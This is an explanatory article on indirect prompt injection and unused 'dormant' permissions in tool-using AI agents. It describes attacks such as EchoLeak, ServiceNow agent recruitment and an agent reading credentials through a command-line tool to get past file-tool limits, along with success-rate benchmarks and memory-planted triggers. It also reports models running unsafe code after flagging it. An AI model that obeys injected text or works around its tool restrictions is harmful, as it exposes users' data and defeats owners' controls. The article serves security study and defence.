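# Prompt injection and dormant permissions in tool-using AI agents

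## Agents, permissions and prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker writes instructions into text that the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its developer or user. If the model can only write text, the usual damage is a bad answer. An AI agent can also open files, send email, change records and run commands, using permissions that its developer or user gave it. A successful injection lets the attacker use those permissions, including some that nobody saw the agent use during testing.

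### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing tool calls and reading their results until the task is done. A tool is any function the model can call, such as one that reads a file or sends an email. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It passes text to the model, executes its tool calls and holds its credentials (the passwords, keys and access tokens that other systems require).

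*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, tool definitions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model can reply with a final message, which ends the turn, or request a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

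In a tool-using agent, the model outputs the name of a tool and some arguments, and the harness runs the tool with its own credentials. The model has no direct access to files or accounts, so the harness or the systems it calls must enforce any limit that holds regardless of what the model writes.

The prompt is a single text that grows as the agent works. Codex gives each message a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) and marks tool output as tool output. These labels are part of the model's input. The model is trained to give them weight, but it can fail to do so. A web page that the agent fetched at the third step is still in the prompt at the thirtieth, unless the harness has replaced the history with a shorter version, as Codex does once a conversation passes a set length.

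Writers define the harness differently. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) includes the loop, tools, context management and guardrails. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published the same month, uses the word only for the instructions and guardrails, and lists tools and environment separately. Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) separates the harness from the environment, meaning the files, browsers and databases the agent acts on. The broader definition is more useful for questions about permissions because it includes both the credentials and the code that uses them. Liu also argues that testing a model alone reveals too little about a deployed agent, since changing the software around the model can change the outcome of the same task.

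Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to servers that supply tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) puts downloads of MCP's main software kits at close to half a billion a month. An MCP server sends the harness a list of tools, each with a name, a schema for the arguments it accepts, and usually a plain-language description. The harness can then place these definitions in the prompt, as Codex does.

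The official tools page of the Model Context Protocol describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own, based on the context and the user's prompts. The first version of the Model Context Protocol (2024) had the same design. Both versions recommend, but do not require, that a person be able to refuse a call, so a harness that never asks for approval still conforms. A server may limit its list of tools to those the caller's credentials allow. It may also change the list over time, so an agent can gain a tool after its testing has ended.

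The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) wrote in March that users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, so the risk depends on the whole session rather than on any single server. Whether an email search tool is safe depends on what else the agent can do. If the agent can also read text from strangers and send data out, a stranger's text may be enough to make it send out private email.

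### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. A developer gives a model standing instructions, such as to translate text or answer only questions about cooking, and the user writes something that overrides them. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and is modeled on SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which gets a model to produce material that its makers trained it to refuse. Prompt injection gets a model to treat one party's text as another party's instructions, and a single attack can do both.

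Early research, such as the work of Perez and colleagues on GPT-3, concerned this direct form. The attacker could divert an application from its purpose or make it reveal its hidden instructions, but only in the attacker's own session. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied cases where the user is innocent and somebody else has written part of what the model reads. They called this indirect prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in material that the model will later retrieve, such as a web page, an email or a code repository.

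Researchers tested prompt injection on a chat application they built with two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. The application could search the web, view the page the user had open, fetch a web address, read and send email, read an address book and keep notes in a memory. The initial prompt described these tools to the model. Every tool returned prepared content, so nothing reached a real system. In one demonstration, an incoming email led the agent to read the address book and forward the same message to the people in it, whose own agents could then pick it up when reading their mail. The sender of that email had no access to the address book or outgoing mail, but the agent had access to both for its owner's convenience. In another demonstration, the agent stored part of the injected text in its memory. After a reset, it came under the attacker's influence again when the user asked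 it to read its notes.

Greshake and colleagues also successfully attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on GPT-4. Their injections were less effective on the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot and lost much of their effect inside larger programs.

These demonstrations show that the attack was possible on the models of early 2023. They do not include an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent completes the attacker's task. Both OpenAI models are long out of date, and measurements on newer models appear alongside the approach of training models to resist prompt injection.

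Greshake and colleagues' explanation of prompt injection has aged better than their examples. They held that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, and they compared processing untrusted text to running arbitrary code. Three years later, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol wrote that models still cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has embedded in a web page or calendar event. Anthropic trains its models to recognise injections and monitors traffic for them, but says that even its combined safeguards are no guarantee. It adds that the more tools an agent can use, the more an attacker can do once an injection succeeds. An indirect injection that gets an agent to carry out the attacker's task is usually called agent hijacking.

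### What counts as a permission

How much an attacker gains depends on what the agent can do, and a list of its tools is a poor guide to that. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as permission to read as contrasted with permission to write. For agents, a more specific definition is needed, in which a permission is a tool together with the range of arguments and resources that the agent's credentials allow it to reach. For example, an agent might use a tool that opens customer records by number every day, but always for the same customer. If its credentials open 50,000 records, the permission covers all 50,000, even though the agent has never opened 49,999 of them.

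Three sets help to keep this straight. Let *G* be the granted permissions, everything the agent can do: all the combinations of tool and arguments that the harness will execute and the systems behind it will accept. Let *N* be the needed permissions, those that the task requires, and *E* the exercised ones, those that the agent used in at least one test run. *E* lies inside *G*, because a call that the system refuses exercises nothing. *N* ought to lie inside *G* as well, or the agent cannot do its job. Then

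dormant permissions = *G* minus *E*

excess permissions = *G* minus *N*

A permission can be dormant without being excess, or excess without being dormant, because dormancy depends on the tests and excess depends on the task. A developer can shrink the dormant set by testing more, without taking any power away from the agent. The excess set shrinks only when somebody withdraws a permission or gives the agent a broader task.

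A permission can be dormant and still needed. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* mentions a store's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter through and insiders may use only in an emergency. The store still needs that exit after a year without a fire. A less familiar but probably fairly common case is an agent that regularly uses a permission it doesn't need. For example, it might open a customer's whole purchase history in every test, because it has access, when the message it was handling would have been enough.

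### A support agent with 12 tools

The following example and its numbers are invented. A company runs an agent that summarises customer support tickets. The agent reads each ticket, looks for a relevant help article and leaves a short note for the staff. Occasionally it also has to ask the customer for a missing detail or pass an urgent case to a specialist, among other tasks. The developer connected the agent to an MCP server that the company had already built for its administrators, which gave it 12 tools. Before release, the developer ran the agent on 200 ordinary tickets.

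| Tool | What a call does | Needed for the task | Exercised in the 200 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | returns the text of a ticket | yes | yes |
| search_help_articles | searches the company's help pages | yes | yes |
| write_internal_note | attaches a note that only staff can see | yes | yes |
| send_email_to_customer | sends an email | yes, rarely | no |
| escalate_ticket | passes the ticket to a specialist | yes, rarely | no |
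| read_any_record | opens any customer's record | no | no |
| update_record | changes a record | no | no |
| delete_record | deletes a record | no | no |
| assign_role | gives an account a role, such as administrator | no | no |
| export_table | copies a whole database table to a file | no | no |
| run_script | runs a program on the company's server | no | no |
| fetch_url | requests a web address | no | no |

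The agent has 12 granted permissions, counting one per tool. It needs five and has exercised three. The other nine are dormant, and seven of those are excess. Coverage, the share of a defined set that testing has reached, is a quarter of the tools. If a developer removed every dormant permission, the agent would lose escalate_ticket as well as delete_record. It could then summarize a customer's report of a stolen account but not escalate it to a specialist.

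Counting by tool also overstates how much the tests covered. Suppose the company has 40,000 tickets on file and the agent's credentials give access to all of them. The 200 tests then reached half of one percent of what read_ticket can return. Whether access to the rest is excess depends on the period considered. Over a year the agent may need any ticket that comes in, but in a single run it needs one. If the harness uses one standing credential for all runs, each run has access to 39,999 tickets it doesn't need. Similarly, the agent needs send_email_to_customer only to write to the customer who sent the ticket. If the tool accepts any address, most of its range is excess even though the tool itself is needed.

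Customers write the tickets, so anyone who can message the company can get text to this agent through a tool it uses in every run.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Computer security had a rule against the seven excess tools long before agents existed. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* (2012) recounts that Jerome Saltzer's 1974 article on Multics, an early system shared by many users, listed five design principles he saw in it. A year later, he and Michael Schroeder expanded the article into a tutorial with eight principles. Under one of these, least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

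In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder justified the principle of least privilege mainly by how it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when a privilege is misused. Under another of their eight principles, which calls for simple designs, they described something close to a dormant permission. A mistake that opens an unwanted access path goes unnoticed in normal use, they wrote, because normal use seldom includes attempts to take such a path.

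The rule is harder to apply to an agent than to a conventional program. With patience, someone can find out which files a conventional program needs by reading its code. An agent's model chooses its steps as it works, and the job itself may be defined by a sentence in a prompt. The developer of the support agent has to decide what belongs in *N*, and could reasonably hesitate over fetch_url if customers often paste links into their tickets.

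Least privilege limits what a misled program can do. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a three-page story that Hardy calls nearly true, describes how a program can be misled. Around 1977, the time-sharing company Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a system directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, and the staff gave it permission to write files in its own directory so that it could save them. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user learned the name of that file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

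The compiler had the right to access the billing file for a different purpose, and it used that right on behalf of a user who didn't have it. Hardy blamed the fact that the compiler drew its authority from both the company and whoever was running it, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. He also observed that the code for debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when the company added the licence. Noticing this would have required examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

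His remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the authority to use it. The user supplies a capability for the output file, the company supplies one for the statistics file, and the compiler uses each capability only to write to its own file. A user without a capability for the billing file cannot direct output there by giving its name. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, later formally defined what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks. It related this to information-flow integrity, roughly the requirement that untrusted data should not influence what trusted parts of a system do.

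The support agent is a deputy in Hardy's sense. A customer has no right to open another customer's record or make anyone an administrator, but the agent can do both. Activation occurs when an input leads the agent to use a dormant permission, such as when the text of a ticket leads it to call read_any_record for the first time. The agent's problem is harder to fix than the compiler's. Tymshare's programmers could have rewritten the compiler to name the authority behind each write. The model, however, chooses a tool based on a prompt that contains both the developer's instructions and the customer's ticket, and the request that reaches the harness has the same form whichever of the two led to it.

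## How an input activates an unused permission

A customer cannot call the support agent's tools directly and can only put text in a ticket. The agent turns that text into a tool call through the same steps it follows in ordinary work, without a crash or a stolen password.

### From a ticket to a tool call

The harness puts the definitions of all 12 tools into the prompt before the agent reads any ticket. For larger collections, *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites guidance from Anthropic that tool definitions can fill more than 50,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) before the model reads a request. In the paper's example, an agent has 58 tools and a typical task needs three to five. The prompt describes the other tools just as fully, so the model has the information it needs to call any of them.

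When the agent calls read_ticket, the harness appends the ticket to the same prompt. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes everything the model receives, both instructions and data, as "glued together into a sequence of tokens". Some harnesses, such as Codex, label the parts, while others discard the information they have about where the parts came from. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect the limits of a user's authority, includes an audit of four systems related to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people control through chat applications. All four check the sender's identity once, to decide whether to let a message in. After that, the model cannot tell whether a request came from its user or from a document. The benchmark pairs authorised cases with unauthorised ones that have the same prompt, document, tool and target. Unless somebody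 adds information about who may do what, the model receives identical input in both cases, so training cannot teach it to tell them apart.

The model then chooses a tool based on the whole prompt, and small changes in wording can change its choice. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) built pairs of prompts that differed in one verb of the request. Replacing a verb such as "write" with one such as "discuss" reliably switched the model from calling a tool to answering directly. They found that the text around the request, including the tool definitions, makes the model more likely to call a tool, and that verbs like "discuss" suppress this tendency. The verbs were in the user's request, so this was not an attack, but an attacker's text is also part of the prompt that determines the model's choice.

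Next, the harness receives the name of a tool and some arguments. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines how the public code of three widely used toolkits handles this step: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the toolkit that connects agents to the payment company Stripe. By default, all three limit which tools or actions the agent can use, but none checks whether the argument values are authorised. A format check can reject a malformed account number, but it cannot distinguish a merchant's account from an attacker's. Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a predetermined call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and the default code ran it against a mock payment system. Developers can add the missing check themselves, so the finding applies only to the default code.

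Finally, the system behind the tool checks the agent's credentials, and they are valid. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that whenever an agent calls a tool, a system should consult both a record of who delegated authority to whom and a record of where each piece of content came from. A credential check covers only the first, because it establishes who is calling but not whose text prompted the call.

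A customer sends the support agent a ticket asking for another customer's record, worded as though retrieving it were part of handling the ticket. When the agent reads the ticket, the model outputs a call to read_any_record with the other customer's number, and the harness sends it to the MCP server under the standing administrator credential. The server returns the record, which is now in the prompt. The model then calls send_email_to_customer and puts the record in the message. Both tools were dormant until this run. Limiting the email tool to the person who sent the ticket would not have prevented this, because here that person is the attacker.

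### The same agent, a different probability

The effect of a crafted ticket can be written as a conditional probability. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes an agent's behaviour by

*p*(*a* | *x*, *e*, *m*, *h*)

where *a* is an action, *x* the current request, *e* the surroundings (including tool descriptions and retrieved documents), *m* the stored memory and configuration, and *h* the state of the harness. Matsuoka uses the formula for hidden backdoors, but it suits ordinary prompt injection just as well. Let *a* be a call to read_any_record. On an ordinary ticket its probability might be one in a million. On a crafted ticket it might be one in ten, or nine in ten. Only *e* has changed. The model, its permissions and the code around it are the same as on the day the developer approved them.

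An average over ordinary tickets is therefore a poor guide to the risk from an attacker, who chooses the ticket. The relevant figure is the highest value of *p* over all the texts that the attacker can write and get the agent to read. The attacker can also try more than once. Park, in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, asks who wins if the model refuses nine times out of ten. At that rate, ten independent attempts give the attacker a 65% chance of at least one success, and 30 give about 96%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one wording will often refuse a similar one, and staff may notice the odd tickets. Even so, a low success rate per attempt is weak protection when the tool can do serious damage.

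Both halves of the claim have some experimental support. *AutoTool* (2025) supports the low probability on ordinary inputs. It found that agents' tool choices follow predictable patterns, in which previous calls strongly influence the next one. An agent that keeps to a few common sequences will seldom call tools outside them.

The best evidence that crafted inputs activate an unused permission with high probability comes from comparing two attacks on the same model. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a benchmark that uses a crude injection and a better-fitted one to request the same dangerous action. The better-fitted injection presents the action as a necessary part of the user's task. The success rate is the share of single attempts in which the model issued an unauthorised call or reproduced a planted secret. In results published in June 2026, the rate rose from 28% with the crude injection to 100%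 with the better-fitted one for GLM-4.7, from 0% to 57% for Gemma 3 12B and from 3% to 46% for Mistral Large. A developer who tested Gemma with only the crude injection would have seen no successful attacks. However, for Latam-GPT, a model built for Latin America, the better-fitted injection succeeded less often than the crude one in Spanish, at 4% against 24%.

Stronger models did much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made no unauthorised calls under the fitted attack. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison relays a later test from July 2026, in which none of 720 attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in the coding agent Claude Code. These models were running in auto mode, in which software screens the agent's actions, so the result reflects both the model and the harness. The test shows that *p* can be very low on a large set of crafted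 inputs, but it doesn't establish the maximum value of *p*.

### Five forms of activation

Activation takes five forms, and one attack can combine several of them.

| Form | What the agent does for the first time | Example in the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unused tool | calls a tool that no test called | a ticket leads it to call assign_role |
| Unused argument range | gives a familiar tool a new kind of argument | read_ticket opens a ticket unrelated to the job |
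| New combination | uses familiar tools in a new order | it reads one customer's ticket and emails the contents to another |
| Borrowed authority | gets another agent to act | it asks a billing agent to issue a refund |
| Delayed activation | acts on text planted earlier | it copies instructions into a note, and a later run follows them |

An unused tool is the simplest case, and a developer can find it by comparing the list of tools with the test logs. But an agent can also use one tool to get around another tool's limits. Willison describes a November 2025 attack on Antigravity, Google's coding environment, in which a web page containing injected instructions led the Gemini model to look for a file of credentials. The file-reading tools blocked access to it, so the model read it with the command-line tool, which had no such rule. A developer who had tested only the file-reading tools would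 have concluded that the agent could not read the file.

An unused argument range is harder to find because the tool itself appears regularly in the logs. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat et al., 2026) describes a clear example from one of two penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) that a team at IBM Research ran in 2025. The test involved a proprietary assistant that developers used to diagnose and fix bugs reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The assistant had a tool for running commands. The developers had compiled a list of approved commands from those it often used in benchmark runs, leaving out any they considered dangerous.

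The developers allowed only approved commands, which is close to what a careful team would do to limit the assistant's permissions to the ones it used. But they checked commands by name, and some approved commands had lesser-known features that could start any other program. The text of a bug report could therefore lead the assistant to run arbitrary code on the company's own platform. From there, the testers reached cloud storage that held copies of other customers' repositories. The company's monitoring also relied on who was calling, so it did not flag this activity, which came from a trusted internal service.

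The second test concerned a platform on which users could build their own agents. One of its tools ran Python code, so the argument was a whole program and the permission covered anything the surrounding container allowed, including unrestricted internet connections and access to security certificates and data left over from earlier sessions. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the container, the model identified it as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The user was the attacker in this test, so it is not evidence about indirect injection, but it does show that a tool's name can reveal little about how much the tool is permitted to do. Eykholt and colleagues established that these paths existed but did not measure how often attempts succeeded. The GitHub assistant ran on self-hosted open-source models from that year.

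Sometimes a tool allows more than even its maker intended. Park, a researcher at the security company TrendAI, found that an MCP server for the PostgreSQL database still had a flaw that let callers get around its read-only limit, though the flaw had been public for more than a year. Users had downloaded the package more than 100,000 times. A person was unlikely to enter the necessary sequence of database commands by accident, but an agent would issue it if a support ticket described it. Docker withdrew the package after TrendAI reported the flaw in January 2026.

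### The lethal trifecta

A combination of tools and arguments can be new even when each one is familiar. The tests have then missed a tool sequence, although no single permission is dormant.

The most dangerous combination of abilities is what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the private data and send it out. Each ability is ordinary, and many assistants would be of little use without them. The three can come from separate tools or from a single MCP server. The official GitHub server, for example, let an agent read public bug reports that anybody could file, read the owner's private repositories, and open pull requests (proposed code changes). In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack in which a public bug report led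 the agent to put private data into a pull request.

The trifecta is a test for data theft and does not cover other kinds of damage, because an attacker who wants to destroy or change something needs no outbound channel. In one of Park's demonstrations, a support ticket led an agent to encrypt every email address in a customer table, using the database's own encryption functions. The attack needed only untrusted text and write permission. Someone who checks only for the trifecta would pass a support agent that can read tickets and call delete_record.

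The outbound channel is also the easiest part to overlook. Sending email is an obvious example, but Willison also includes loading an image from the web and offering the user a link to click, since the address of an image or a link can carry data to whoever runs the server.

### EchoLeak: a channel outside the list of tools

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's mail, files and chats. In January 2025 the security company Aim Labs found that an outsider could extract data from it by sending an employee one email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the company's account. The email sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question on a related subject. Copilot then retrieved the email along with internal material. The email's instructions led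 the model, GPT-4, to pick out sensitive details and write them into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, and a Microsoft service that the browser was allowed to contact relayed the request, with the details, to the attacker's server.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that Copilot could not send email on its own. Only employees could talk to it. The page that displayed its answers could contact an outside server, but a list of Copilot's own permissions would have shown that it could read the user's data and write an answer to that same user, which sounds safe. A security review therefore has to include in the granted set *G* whatever other software does automatically with the agent's output. The support agent could have the same problem. Its write_internal_note tool, which it uses in every run, makes notes that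 only staff can see, but the tool is an outbound channel if the staff's browsers load images in those notes.

Ravia calls the flaw an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data that the source has no right to. In Hardy's terms, the email's author used Copilot as a confused deputy. Ravia also writes that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no setting available to a customer's administrators could have prevented the attack. Aim Labs was selling protection against such attacks, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a vulnerability database run by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also lists the flaw as critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on June 11. Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

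Reddy and Gujral overstate EchoLeak's novelty when they also call it the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a production system. Willison lists 14 earlier demonstrations against released products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. Ravia makes a narrower claim, that EchoLeak was new because the victim did not have to click on anything or point the assistant at the malicious text.

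In September 2025, researchers at Noma Security demonstrated the same kind of channel in Salesforce's agent. Text submitted through a public contact form could make the agent leak sales data in the address of an image. The browser blocked images from unapproved sites, but one approved domain had expired, and the researchers registered it. The expired domain had opened an outbound channel without any change to the agent. Newer versions of Copilot have also needed further repairs. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records another flaw, published in June 2026, that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network.

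### Authority borrowed from another agent

An agent that can ask other agents for help has, in effect, some of their permissions. The best-documented example is an attack on the Now Assist agents on ServiceNow's platform, which many large organisations use to handle IT requests. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found the attack in 2025, and the company published it that November.

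Costello used two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One reads and summarises tickets to categorise incidents. The other can read, create and update records in any of a broad family of tables that the platform uses for tasks. He made both available only to an administrator. He then created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read other people's, and filed a ticket as that user. In its description field, he told whatever agent read the ticket to copy the description of a second, confidential ticket into this one, and to find another agent if it could not do so itself.

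When the administrator had the first agent process the new ticket, that agent recruited the record-management agent, which opened the confidential ticket and copied its contents into the new one. The ordinary user owned the new ticket and could now read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and, where email was enabled, to send record contents outside the organisation. AppOmni does not report an attack success rate or say which model was running.

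Three default settings let one agent recruit another. The language model had to support agent discovery, the feature agents use to find one another, and both available models did. The agents had to be on the same team, and ServiceNow automatically put agents on the same team when an administrator deployed them to the same chat channel. Each agent also had to be discoverable, which it became when it was published. One background component then managed the flow of the task, and another searched the team for an agent that could perform the next part. According to AppOmni, most users and even many administrators did not know these components existed. The attack also required tools that ran without a person's approval.

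By default, an agent ran with the privileges of whoever had started the interaction. Here that was the administrator, who was entitled to read the confidential ticket, so every access check passed. ServiceNow's documentation describes this arrangement in *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* (2025), which states that an agent's access control lists determine who may invoke it, not what it can do afterwards. The later *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* (2026) calls the assumption that these lists also limit the agent's actions "a common source of confusion".

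ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risk. The Hacker News quotes Costello as calling the discovery alarming because it was "expected behavior" under certain default settings and not a bug in the AI. Both descriptions are accurate. Each setting has a reasonable purpose, and an administrator who looked only at the categorising agent would have seen something that reads tickets and writes summaries. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for this kind of behaviour, so it had a reason to make the risk sound serious, but ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour, and its documentation shows whose privileges applied. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, classes the finding as risk research and not as an incident. It also lists no third-party testing of ServiceNow's agents.

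In December 2025 ServiceNow added role masking, which limits an agent to a chosen subset of the invoking user's roles. According to Chen, a ServiceNow employee, developers must now configure it. A mask that leaves out the administrator role should stop an agent from assigning that role to an attacker. It would do less against the copied ticket, because the checks that ServiceNow describes for the workflow, the agent and the tool all compare roles, and none checks who wrote the text that led to the request. If the record-management agent needs to read and update tickets for its normal work, its mask must include roles that would also allow the copying.

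### Delayed activation

In all these cases the harmful text has no effect until an agent reads it, which can happen much later and can be triggered by someone who means no harm. Anyone who could open a bug report could plant instructions for the GitHub assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested, but the assistant did nothing until the repository's owner put a special tag on the report. The developers regarded the tag as a safeguard because, in their view, an owner who applied it was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But the owner was asking for help with a bug and could easily miss the planted text.

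The user action that completes an attack can also come after the agent has finished. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without asking for approval. These emails went only to the person whose data they contained, but they could include images from an outside server. When the user opened such an email, the request for the images sent data to that server, which could include links for downloading the user's files without a password. A log of the agent's run would show one permitted email to the user.

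Memory allows a longer delay, as in the demonstration by Greshake and colleagues of an injection stored in an agent's notes. Matsuoka separates the two parts of such an attack, the stored rule and the trigger. Let *T* equal 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. Then

*p*(*a* | *x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) = *p*_mal(*a* | *x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) if *T* = 1

*p*(*a* | *x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) = *p*_benign(*a* | *x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) if *T* = 0

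where the two probabilities on the right describe malicious and normal behaviour. The trigger need not be a strange phrase. It could be an ordinary pair of topics in one email, a date, or the presence of a particular tool. Different people can supply the rule and the trigger, months apart. An agent without the stored rule will ignore the trigger, and an agent with the rule behaves normally until the trigger arrives, so examining either part alone may reveal nothing.

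A delayed attack could also change the agent's permissions. Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw as it stood in February 2026 and found that it usually ran with all its user's privileges and could access its own code and configuration. In theory, an injection could make the agent switch off its own security features, and every later run would then start with more permissions than its owner had reviewed.

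Researchers have separately demonstrated planted memories, triggers and the misuse of broad credentials, often with high success rates. Matsuoka also considers a large-scale attack in which one trigger sets off the same destructive rule in many agents and the damage extends to their backups. In the evidence he reviewed up to August 5, 2026, he found no public record of an attack that included all of those stages.

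## Why ordinary testing does not reveal it

Even if the support agent handled all 200 test tickets well and never called any of its nine dormant tools, the developer would still know very little about how it would treat a crafted ticket. There are several reasons, and running more tests of the same kind helps with only some of them.

### Tests follow the intended use

A functional test gives a program an input from the job it is meant to do and checks that the result is what the developer wanted. Answering a ticket about a late delivery does not require deleting a record or appointing an administrator, so a competent model will not use those tools, whether or not another ticket could cause it to.

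The vulnerable agent described earlier opens another customer's record on nine in ten crafted tickets but on only one in a million ordinary tickets. It therefore has a 99.98% chance (0.999999^200) of handling 200 ordinary tickets without opening another customer's record, compared with 100% for a safe agent. Because both agents are almost equally likely to pass, a clean set of tests gives the developer almost no evidence that the agent is safe.

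A test that checks only the finished note could also miss a stray tool call, since the agent can open an unrelated record on the way and still pass. Some developers do check which tools the agent chooses. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent whose evaluations check whether the model picks the expected sequence of tools. But whoever writes such a test again bases the expected sequence on the intended use.

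Dai and colleagues examined 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 GitHub stars as of May 2026. They found conventional tests in 137 (87%) and security or safety tests in 95 (61%), but tests for prompt injection or similar attacks in only eight (5%). In 45 projects, they identified a path by which untrusted text might influence a later tool call or disclosure of data. At least 37 of those 45 therefore had no tests for such attacks in their public code. Some developers may keep attack tests private, which the study would not have counted, and the tests that do exist may be poor.

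*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar imbalance in 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications. More than 70% of the testing effort went to predictable parts such as tools and workflows. Less than 5% went to the part where the model plans what to do, and prompts appeared in about 1% of tests. This is understandable, since a function that parses a date is much easier to test than a model's judgement. However, prompt injection works through the prompt and the model's choice of action, which developers test least.

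### Code coverage

Developers often judge their tests by code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that run during testing. A branch is one possible outcome of a decision in the code. In a conventional support program, deleting a record would usually have its own branch, and a coverage report would show if no test had reached it. An agent's harness may have no such branch, because it takes a tool's name from the model's output, looks it up in a list and runs whatever it finds there. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) includes an example harness in which the same few lines do this for every tool. Once a test has called read_ticket, those lines count as covered, even if no test has called delete_record.

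A coverage report may also fail to show that the tool's own code is unused. The support agent's tools are on an MCP server, a separate program that the agent's coverage report leaves out. Even when the tools and the agent share a codebase, developers tend to test the tools directly. Hasan and colleagues found that 40% of the tests in applications were for tools, parsers and similar resources. A direct test of delete_record marks its lines as covered, although no model has ever chosen to call it.

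Test coverage is often low. Xiong and colleagues measured it in ten widely used open-source agents, including OpenClaw. On average, the existing tests ran 44% of the lines of harness code that depend on the model's output. The researchers also planted small faults in this code, and the tests caught about a third of them. In Kimi Code, the best of the ten, the tests ran 93% of the lines and caught 71% of the faults.

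All ten projects make heavy use of stand-ins for the model, which return replies that a developer wrote in advance. Such a test can show that the harness handles a call correctly, but not whether a real model would make that call. Even Kimi Code's figures therefore do not measure what a model would do.

Such tests are still worth having. Xiong and colleagues built a tool that generates more of them, and it found 122 bugs in the harnesses, 88 of them previously unknown. They also sampled 30 policy checks, the points in a harness that determine whether an action is allowed. The existing tests covered every outcome for only 15. For the other 15, the developers may not know whether a refusal works, which matters if they are relying on it to stop a hijacked agent.

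*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes five measures that suit agents better, including the share of tools that the agent has called. The support agent scored a quarter on this measure, which has the weakness already noted that a single trivial call is enough to count a tool as covered.

### Log4Shell

Ordinary software can also run a line of code all day without using one of the paths that line can take. A well-known recent example is Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free library that Java programmers use to record what their programs do. Thousands of other software packages include Log4j.

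The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) traces the flaw to July 2013, when a member of the open-source community submitted code for a feature that let Log4j look up data through a Java directory service. The project's team reviewed the code and accepted it. But Log4j also carried out lookups it found in the messages it was logging. Anyone who could get a suitable string into a log could therefore make Log4j fetch and run a program from a server they controlled. Many applications log text that strangers send them, such as user names and search terms.

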